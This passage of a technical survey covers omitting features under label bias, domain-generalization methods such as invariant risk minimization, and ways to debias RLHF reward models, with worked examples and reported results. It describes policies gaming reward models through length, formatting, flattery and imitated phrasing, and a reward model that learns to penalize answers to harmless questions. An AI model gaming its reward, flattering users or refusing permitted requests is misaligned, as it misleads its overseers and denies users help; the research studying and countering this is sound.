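All these arguments for hiding an attribute depend on valuing equal treatment or suspecting that the decision-maker is prejudiced. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a different reason to omit a feature: including it can make predictions less accurate. This can happen under label bias, when the outcome in the training data is a distorted measure of the one that matters. For instance, courts want to predict crime, but their records show arrests.

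Suppose police detect half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Two people, one from each, had two arrests last year, which suggests about four offences by the first and eight by the second. The average in both places is four, and people tend to move halfway back to the average. The expected figures for next year are then:

| Neighbourhood | Offences | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
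| Heavily policed | 4 | 2 |
| Lightly policed | 6 | 1.5 |

If a model trained on arrests uses the neighbourhood as an input, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads this as a forecast of crime ranks the two people in the wrong order. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

The general result compares two models trained on the recorded outcome. One uses features *X*, and the other also uses *Z*. Among people with the same *X*, let *D* be the amount by which adding *Z* changes the prediction. *D* averages zero within such a group, so adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on the true outcome *Y* by

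Var(*D*) − 2·Cov(*D*, *Y*).

If the covariance of *D* and *Y* is negative or zero, the change can't be negative, so adding *Z* never helps, and it does harm whenever it affects the predictions. When the prediction depends linearly on *Z*, this happens if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. The formula also shows that *Z* can do harm even when these correlations have the same sign, if the model gives it too much weight. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent noise, adding information doesn't hurt.

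The researchers tried this on records of 25,918 felony arrests. Nobody knows how many offences these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The better choice therefore depends on which assumption is right, and the simulation can't settle that.

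Health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and often train them to predict spending, although the aim is to find the patients with the greatest need. White patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future spending, one on 150 features and the other on the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending, race, sex and age. They measured need by whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who met that threshold, and also more Black patients.

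In that case, leaving out information improved both accuracy and equity. This isn't evidence for hiding race alone, because the smaller model also left out past spending, which directly reflects unequal access to care. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy. Training on a direct measure of need would address the cause of the problem.

If the gap between two groups' recorded base rates comes partly from label bias, some of the "errors" that parity requires under the Zhao and Gordon bound may in fact correct biased records. A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the recorded outcome, but needs additional information to know how it relates to the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to test whether a feature helps.

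## Does discarding information help models in new domains?

Most of the methods so far need someone to identify the spurious feature. If the training data come from several sources, differences between the sources can help identify it. Domain generalization means training a model on data from several environments, such as hospitals or camera locations, and then using it in a new one. The usual goal is to minimize error in the worst environment where the model might be used. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that this is hopeless without some restriction on the environments, because there could always be one where all the model's answers are wrong. Researchers therefore assume that the link between the core features and the label is the same in every environment.

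Suppose the boat photographs come from two websites. The hull clue is right 90% of the time on both, while blue is right 98% of the time on the first and 92% on the second. Ordinary training pools the photographs, so blue is right 95% of the time overall, as before. Comparing the sites shows that blue's reliability varies, which is a reason to distrust it on a third site. But if blue were right 95% of the time on both sites, it would look as stable as the hull clue, so the comparison wouldn't expose it.

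### One classifier that is best everywhere

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The model consists of a representation Φ and a classifier *w* that makes predictions from it. Training minimizes the total loss Σ *R*ᵉ(*w*∘Φ) over the environments *e*, while requiring the same *w* to be the best possible classifier for Φ in each one.

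If Φ contains only blue, the best classifier is 98% confident on the first site and 92% confident on the second, so no single *w* is best on both. Keeping both blue and the hull also fails, because blue would need a different weight on each site. If Φ contains only the hull, 90% confidence is right on both sites, so the same *w* is best on both. The condition rules out blue only if the loss depends on confidence. If the loss counted only wrong answers, "follow blue" would be the best rule on both sites and would meet the condition.

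Solving this exactly means running one optimization inside another, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes as generally infeasible. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

1. Compute the model's average loss in each environment.
2. Imagine multiplying the model's output by a number *w*, currently 1, and compute how fast each environment's loss would change as *w* changes.
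3. Square these rates, multiply them by λ, and add them to the losses.
4. Update the model to lower the total.

A model that follows blue with 95% confidence is underconfident on the first site and overconfident on the second. Its rates on the two sites are −0.088 and +0.088, which cancel in ordinary training, but their squares add up. A model that follows the hull with 90% confidence has a rate of zero on both sites. The hull model still has the higher ordinary loss (0.325 against 0.199, in natural-log units), so it beats the blue model only when λ is above about 16.

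For linear regression with *d* input dimensions, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is guaranteed to find a predictor that works in every environment if there are more than 2*d* training environments and they differ enough from one another. A representation with 1,000 dimensions would need more than 2,000 environments, and few datasets have more than a handful.

### Hiding the environment

Domain-adversarial training also uses several environments. It applies the adversarial method described earlier, with the environment in place of race or gender. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the adversary is a domain classifier, which is trained to predict the environment from the representation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the aim as learning features that are "domain-invariant and discriminative at the same time".

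Domain-adversarial training was originally designed for domain adaptation, where the developer already has unlabelled examples from the new environment. In domain generalization, the developer has no such examples, so the domain classifier has to distinguish between the training environments instead.

This removes features whose frequency differs between environments, but those may not be the features whose reliability differs. If half the photographs on each website show boats, blue suggests a boat in half the photographs on both. A domain classifier that sees only blue can then only guess which website a photograph came from, so a representation containing only the shortcut passes the test and scores 95% in training.

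The method can also remove a core feature. Suppose half the animals in one place are cows, compared with a tenth in another. A representation that perfectly identifies cows also carries information about the place, so training penalizes it. If the representation has the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of animals as cows in each. Its error rates in the two places must therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points, by the argument used earlier for equal approval rates.

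Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in the two environments, then

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ · (*d*(labels) − *d*(representations))²,

provided the labels differ at least as much as the representations. Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With perfect alignment, the bound for the cows is only 7.3 points, so it is much looser than the simple argument in this case. It still shows that, when label frequencies differ, better alignment raises the minimum total error.

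Alignment can also fail when label frequencies are equal. In the same paper's counterexample, inputs in the first environment are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. In the second, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both. Adding 1 to the first set and subtracting 1 from the second aligns them exactly, but it gives inputs with opposite labels the same value. For example, −0.25 and 1.75 both become 0.75. Any classifier that reads only the aligned inputs is therefore wrong in exactly one environment at each point, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

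Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks to transfer between three datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the original dataset kept improving. This fits the theory, though other problems with adversarial training could produce the same pattern.

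### When the core features contain all the information

IRM also has a blind spot, and a bottleneck can cover it. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish two situations:

- **Fully informative core features:** once the core features are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. Most photographs labelled by people are like this, because the labeller looked at the animal and not the grass.
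- **Partially informative core features:** the rest of the input still helps. The boat example is like this, because blue is usually right when the hull clue is wrong.

Their two-variable example covers the first situation. Cows and camels are equally common. The core feature is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, so it always gives the label. The background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The probability that it equals the core feature varies between environments but is always above one half. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

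Any classifier that gives the animal more weight than the background makes no errors in any training environment. If the loss counts wrong answers, all of these classifiers are therefore optimal and meet IRM's condition. Yet most of them still use the background, and adding more training environments, even infinitely many, doesn't help. With a weight of 1 on the animal and 0.5 on the background, a cow on ordinary sand scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the classifier correctly labels it a cow. If a new environment has a stronger sand signal, say −3, the cow scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier labels it a camel.

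A bottleneck favors the shortest representation that causes no errors. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, keeping both features takes 1.47 bits, while keeping either one takes 1 bit. Keeping only the background causes errors, so the bottleneck favors keeping only the animal. If the background matched every time, the bottleneck wouldn't favor either one.

### Why both constraints can be necessary

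The earlier calculation, in which a bottleneck always favored the shortcut over the core clue, is an example of the second situation. Blue adds information about the label in that calculation, so compression keeps it.

In a starker example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label is the XOR of two core bits, with some random errors. In training, a spurious bit matches the label more often than the XOR does, but its error rate varies between environments. The core features take two bits and predict less well, so the bottleneck discards them and keeps the spurious bit. IRM discards the spurious bit because its error rate varies.

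An input can contain both kinds of spurious feature, one that is redundant given the core features and one that adds information. The bottleneck removes the first and invariance removes the second. The combined method minimizes

Σ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · (IRM penalty) + γ · Var(Φ)].

The last term is the variance of the model's output. It stands in for the number of bits because a bell curve has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with the same variance.

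The bottleneck can also speed up learning. In the cow example, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using the background, but very slowly. By the time training with the bottleneck has cut the background's weight to 0.1% of the animal's, the figure under ordinary training is still at least 9%.

### Where no algorithm can succeed

Even the combination requires the core features in the new environment to take only values that occurred in training, though the frequencies of those values may change. This condition is called support overlap. Suppose every training cow scores above 1 on some measure of shape and every camel scores below −1. A boundary at 0.5 and one at −0.5 both fit the data perfectly. If the new environment contains animals that score 0, the two boundaries classify them differently, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. According to the theorem, when a gap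 like this separates the classes and the core features may take new values, every deterministic algorithm fails in some possible environment. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough training points determine the line everywhere, including at values not seen in training.

For linear classification, the guarantees are:

| Information in core features | New core values all seen in training | New spurious values all seen in training | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
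|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or part | No | Either | No | No | No | No |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Part | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, ERM and IRM also need the training data to include every combination of core and spurious values that appears in the new environment. "No" means the method can fail in some environment, though it may work in others.

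The experiments agree with the table only in part. Accuracy in new environments, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Core features | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | Part | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Coloured digits, clean labels | All | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Animals in camera traps | All | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
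| COCO objects | All | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The results on the digits closely matched the theory. With noisy labels, the bottleneck alone did no better than guessing between two classes. On the photographs, combining the two constraints did worse than the bottleneck alone, which the researchers attributed to tuning. The combination also failed on an artificial version of the cow problem with six environments, where its error was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies has a theoretical reason to use both constraints but no assurance that the combination will train well.

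The theory also assumes that the core and spurious features are a linear mixture of the inputs. With pixels, a network would first have to separate these features, and known methods for doing so require strong assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for domain generalization, each tested in its own way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite covering 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. It found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) had better average accuracy than the published state of the art, even when compared with the best competitor on each dataset. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

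Some newer methods have since beaten ERM. The PACS dataset has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS results of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 81.4% for a method that aligns the distributions of representations. The best result, 87.3%, came from a mixture of experts, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network.

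Discarding information hasn't worked well with pretrained models either. CLIP is a 2021 image model trained on pictures and their captions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that CLIP performed worse after domain-adversarial training than after ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because forcing the whole image encoder to discard information about the environment made it lose useful features. The paper's own method instead encourages the encoder to represent the environment and applies invariance only where the model makes its decision.

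*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that use language models to detect malicious prompts. Classifiers using Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training. Seven remedies, including domain-adversarial training and reweighting, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy was a projection that removed directions identifying the dataset. These overlapped with the directions identifying malicious prompts, so the projection removed useful information too. The researchers didn't tune the remedies exhaustively.

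More varied training data seems to help more than discarding information. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a growing consensus that varied training data is the main reason CLIP works well on unfamiliar pictures, and its own experiments support this. When other researchers retrained CLIP only on natural images, its advantage over older classifiers mostly disappeared. Varied training data also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret, because sketches aren't a new domain for a model pretrained on many of them.

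### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

A more serious problem is that many benchmarks can't show the benefit of discarding a shortcut. In the boat example, suppose blue is right 93% of the time on the third website. A model that follows blue scores 93% there, and one that follows the hull scores 90%, so the shortcut still scores higher even though the site is new. Withholding blue improves the score only if blue is right less than 90% of the time.

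In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) checked leading datasets for "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that score higher in the training environments also score higher in new ones. They prove that this pattern disappears when a benchmark penalizes reliance on spurious features, but most of the datasets showed it. On this view, the good results of empirical risk minimization (ERM) are weak evidence of how well it handles shortcuts, because the tests seldom contained a shortcut that failed.

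Earlier evidence supports this. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, of DomainBed's datasets, only the coloured digits have a deliberately built-in link between environment and label. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted shortcuts in medical data and found that special methods beat ordinary training (ERM) significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong. Even then, they did much worse than ERM on data without the shortcut, so better benchmarks wouldn't necessarily show that the methods work.

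A model with good average accuracy in a new environment can also be relying on a shortcut that fails on some examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched the new environment for examples on which the models that did best in the training environment did worst. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models between training-environment and new-environment accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only about 250 of 3,929 pictures.

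The researchers searched for negative correlations, so finding some is unsurprising. But they checked the subsets on models they hadn't used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the examples misclassified most often gave the same result. A shortcut is a plausible cause, though the method doesn't identify one.

### Keeping the unstable feature

Even when a shortcut does fail, discarding it may waste information. In the original two-clue example, blue agrees with the label only 5% of the time after the change. A model that knew this could reverse the clue and score 95%, five points more than the hull model. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn the new relationship without any labels from the new environment:

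1. Train a predictor on the core features alone, using IRM or a similar method.
2. Use it to give provisional labels to unlabelled examples from the new environment.
3. Measure how the unstable feature relates to these labels, and correct for the predictor's known error rate.
4. Combine the two predictions by adding their log-odds, adjusted for how common each label is.

In the example, the hull gives provisional labels that are right 90% of the time. Blue agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14% of the time. The correction gives

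(0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05,

which is exactly blue's true reliability. The student can therefore become more accurate than its teacher. With a weaker core clue, the method needs more unlabelled data but still reaches the right answer, as long as the clue is better than guessing.

The proof requires the core and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment, and the core predictor's confidence to match its accuracy. If blur made both kinds of feature unreliable in the same photographs, they would not be independent and the correction would be wrong. In a simulation that met the independence condition, ERM scored 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and the adaptive method 89.2%. In one that broke it, the adaptive method still scored 88.6%, close to the maximum of 90%. On PACS, adaptation added 2 to 3 points in each of the four styles. On medical images from different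 hospitals, all the methods did about equally well when properly tuned.

These results are a good argument against permanently discarding a feature when unlabelled data from the new environment will be available. But the method has to withhold the unstable features from the first predictor. If that predictor used blue, its provisional labels would be wrong wherever blue was misleading, and the second step would learn those errors. The developer also needs enough examples to measure how the unstable features relate to the label in the new environment, and that relationship must then stay the same. A hospital with a new scanner can collect a few thousand unlabelled images before relying on the adapted model, but it needs a predictor that works without those images for its first patients.

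## Can it make reward models harder to game?

A new hospital scanner produces the same images whatever the diagnostic model predicts. A reward model has no such stable environment, because the policy keeps changing its outputs to raise the score. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one.
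2. A developer trains a reward model *r* to minimize −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first response.
3. The developer trains a policy to maximize its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far it can drift.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

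The third step can amplify it further. Suppose two responses are equally good, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41. The best policy for the third step multiplies its starting odds of writing the longer response by e^(gap/τ). If it wrote each response half the time before training, and τ is 0.1, the results for this and weaker preferences are:

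| People choose the response with the feature | Reward gap | Trained policy uses the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 69% |

If the developer removes the reward for length but people also choose bulleted lists 55% of the time, the policy still learns to write lists in 88% of its responses.

Balancing average response lengths in the training data may not stop a reward model from favoring longer responses. In the preference data Li and colleagues used for the information penalty described earlier, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on these data still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score.

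They measured this on RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong response. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that always gave the more elaborate response a higher score would be 100% accurate on Easy and 0% on Hard.

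### Compressing the representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply an information bottleneck to the reward model. Their method, InfoRM, maximizes

*I*(*S*;*Y*) − β · *I*(*X*;*S*|*Y*),

where *X* is the pair of responses, *S* the internal representation and *Y* the human choice. The second term charges for information about the responses beyond what the choice itself reveals. Training works as in the earlier bottleneck, except that a small network turns the noisy representation into a reward. The objection that Li and colleagues raised to general compression was aimed at methods like InfoRM, whose objective doesn't name any bias and so can't guarantee to remove one.

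InfoRM's gains on reward-model benchmarks were small. Across four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on RM-Bench and by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, a more general test. Accuracy on data like the training set changed little in most cases.

The researchers also use the compressed representation to detect reward hacking. They record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the representations of responses from the starting model. For a new response with representation *s*, they compute the Mahalanobis distance

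*D*(*s*) = √((*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ)),

which measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. If ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independent direction, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The policy then trains on its reward minus γ·*D*(*s*).

Responses that GPT-4 labelled as padded, off-topic or excessively cautious tended to be outliers in InfoRM's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking. The penalty can't stop a hack that stays close to ordinary responses, and it discourages good responses that are unlike anything the starting model wrote.

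### Penalizing a named bias

Li and colleagues' method, DIR ("debiasing via information optimization for reward models"), is the penalty described earlier on information about a named attribute. The exact length of a response is hard to predict from its representation, so the attribute they use is whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A small classifier predicts this from the difference between the two responses' representations. For each batch, training first improves the classifier, then updates the reward model to predict the human choice while making the classifier's task harder.

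On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Length still accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28% (the squares of the correlations). But these correlations pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts may call for long answers that also earn high scores. The correlations therefore don't show how strongly length affects the ranking of answers to one prompt, which is what matters when a policy chooses between them.

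In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in 40% of the training data, putting it in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to rejected responses in the test set. The ordinary reward model identified the better response 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. InfoRM's general compression achieved most of DIR's improvement, even though it does not target the phrase. Real flattery varies far more than one fixed phrase, so it is probably harder to remove.

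Penalizing length and the added phrase together weakened both corrections. Accuracy on the same test was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% for the phrase penalty alone. The length correlation was 0.445, compared with 0.424 for the length penalty alone and 0.481 with no penalty. But overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both penalties, at 70.0%, compared with 67.3% with neither.

The researchers also compared DIR with dropping examples. They added a small number of pairs, about 2% of the data, whose labels falsely favoured bold text or lists. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR and removing the false pairs each brought both figures down to about 52% or lower. Removing the pairs also lowered scores on all four parts of RewardBench, by 3.7 to 7.6 points, while DIR lowered one score and raised three. Such a large drop from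 removing so few pairs, all with false labels, is surprising, and some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

### Projecting out a direction

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this with a form of linear erasure they call mechanistic reward shaping. They collect the final-layer representations *h* of responses with and without a feature, such as long and short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p*. They then replace each representation with

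*h* − α(*p*·*h*)*p*,

where α is usually 1. To correct several biases, they first make the directions perpendicular to each other, then subtract each one.

Erasing an attribute inside a network can fail because later nonlinear layers reconstruct it. Here the edit comes just before the part that outputs the reward. If that part is linear, with weights *w*, the edit subtracts α(*w*·*p*)(*p*·*h*) from the score. When α is 1, the long and short answers used to find the direction have the same average reward, though individual long answers can still score higher or lower than short ones.

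Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 based on DeBERTa. For the length test they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same language model then expanded the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often in either version. The percentages were:

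| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model seems to do well on verbose solutions only because it gives longer text higher scores. When solutions don't differ in length, it can't tell correct ones from incorrect ones, and the projection can't add that ability.

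The same method also reduced reward models' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Bias towards answers in a particular position in a list also fell, but the drop was significant in only some models. General ability barely changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test, was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% after the length, position and uncertainty edits together.

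### When a correction goes too far

The four newer models in the table have the opposite bias to DeBERTa. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the models now penalize length. The Allen Institute's model prefers the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one is concise, and 44% of the time when the correct one is verbose. A policy trained against such a model could learn to omit useful explanation.

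Yet on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models tend to give longer responses higher rewards, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. The projection slightly raised these correlations because it was correcting a penalty on long correct answers. A developer who saw only the positive correlation and pushed it towards zero could make that penalty worse. When longer responses are often more complete, the correlation should not be zero. This is why the penalty for graders of spoken English, described earlier, was designed to bring the correlation to the human level instead.

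The projection can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues appended a confidence rating of low, medium or high to each answer, then measured the rank correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and whether it chose the correct answer. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it unchanged. The Llama-based model was already using the ratings sensibly, and the full edit removed that useful information.

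### Biases that resist projection

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, is harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong answer suggested by a user. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

A projection that removed the difference between agreeing and disagreeing made the reward models less likely to accept correct suggestions from users. With the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, on a set of mixed reasoning tasks, deference to wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it accepted the correction on 16.8% of questions, down from 57.0%. On the maths problems, the Allen Institute's model deferred more to wrong users (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted fewer correct suggestions (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Agreement with the user is partly a core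 feature, because users are often right, so no single direction separates harmful agreement from useful agreement.

The same study found that reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the researchers calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write the text, compared with the median of the other nine. The rank correlation between this relative likelihood and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A policy could therefore raise its score by imitating a favoured model's phrasing. Fein and colleagues argue that a single linear edit can't fix this because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt.

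They also warn that when spurious features are correlated with quality and with each other, correcting one bias tends to shift the reward model's reliance to another. Masking only one of several shortcuts has the same problem.

### Reweighting the preference data

Wang and colleagues return to the training data. Their method, patterning, gives each preference pair a weight based on its estimated effect on RM-Bench. It works as follows:

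1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Explore nearby settings of its weights with noisy gradient descent, recording the loss on each training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
3. Estimate how counting a pair more heavily would affect each benchmark loss. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and calculate the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
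5. Retrain with the new weights. If a weight is negative, swap the chosen and rejected responses and use its absolute value.

The simpler of two main targets used only the three difficulty levels. The other set separate targets for each level in five areas, including maths and safety. With a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy in percent was:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
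|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard but lost 14.0 on Easy. Some loss on Easy is expected, because style had been helping the model choose correctly there. The model also got worse at judging harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Its accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

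The researchers traced much of that failure to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal and chosen a much longer answer. Patterning had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Restoring their weights to 1 shrank the drop on these questions from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard. Length was a clue worth discarding in these pairs, but the model also learned from them not to refuse harmless requests.

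Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting the pairs by difference in length alone, with weights of similar size, and this did much worse. It reversed the bias, leaving accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more than patterning did. Patterning's weights depend on more than length, so they can preserve the influence of some pairs that a simple length rule would down-weight.

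The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test. Estimating the effects of the training pairs also took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. The weights could be reused for other models in the same family, raising accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, they raised it by only 2.8 points.

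Better data can do more than any of these corrections. Wang and colleagues report 86.5% accuracy on Hard for the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which its developers trained on 26 million curated pairs. But when Fein and colleagues tested this model, it still marked down hedged correct answers by 27 points and favored answers that agreed with mistaken users 31% of the time. Curation largely fixed the bias that RM-Bench measures but left others that a policy could exploit.

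### Training a policy against the corrected model

All the results so far come from scoring fixed responses. Only the studies of InfoRM and DIR trained policies with reinforcement learning:

| Method | Optimization against the reward model | How the researchers judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Reinforcement learning on two full sets of prompts, long enough for the ordinary reward model to fail | GPT-4 |
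| DIR | Reinforcement learning, one pass over 20,000 prompts | Qwen3-235B, plus nine ability benchmarks |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Choosing the best of 64 responses, with no training | Length-adjusted win rates and correct maths answers |
| Patterning | None | Not applicable |

Miao and colleagues trained four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the policies improved at first and then deteriorated. With InfoRM, performance on prompts about helpfulness no longer collapsed. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the InfoRM policies beat ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty 62% to 71% of the time, and lost 9% to 15% of the time.

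On prompts that test harmlessness, compression alone was much less effective, and performance still declined somewhat late in training. Against the same KL-penalized competitor, the percentages of wins and losses were:

| Policy | InfoRM: wins | InfoRM: losses | With outlier penalty: wins | With outlier penalty: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 28.4 | 42.8 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 18.8 |
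| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 32.9 | 45.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 | 37.8 | 33.9 | 27.1 |

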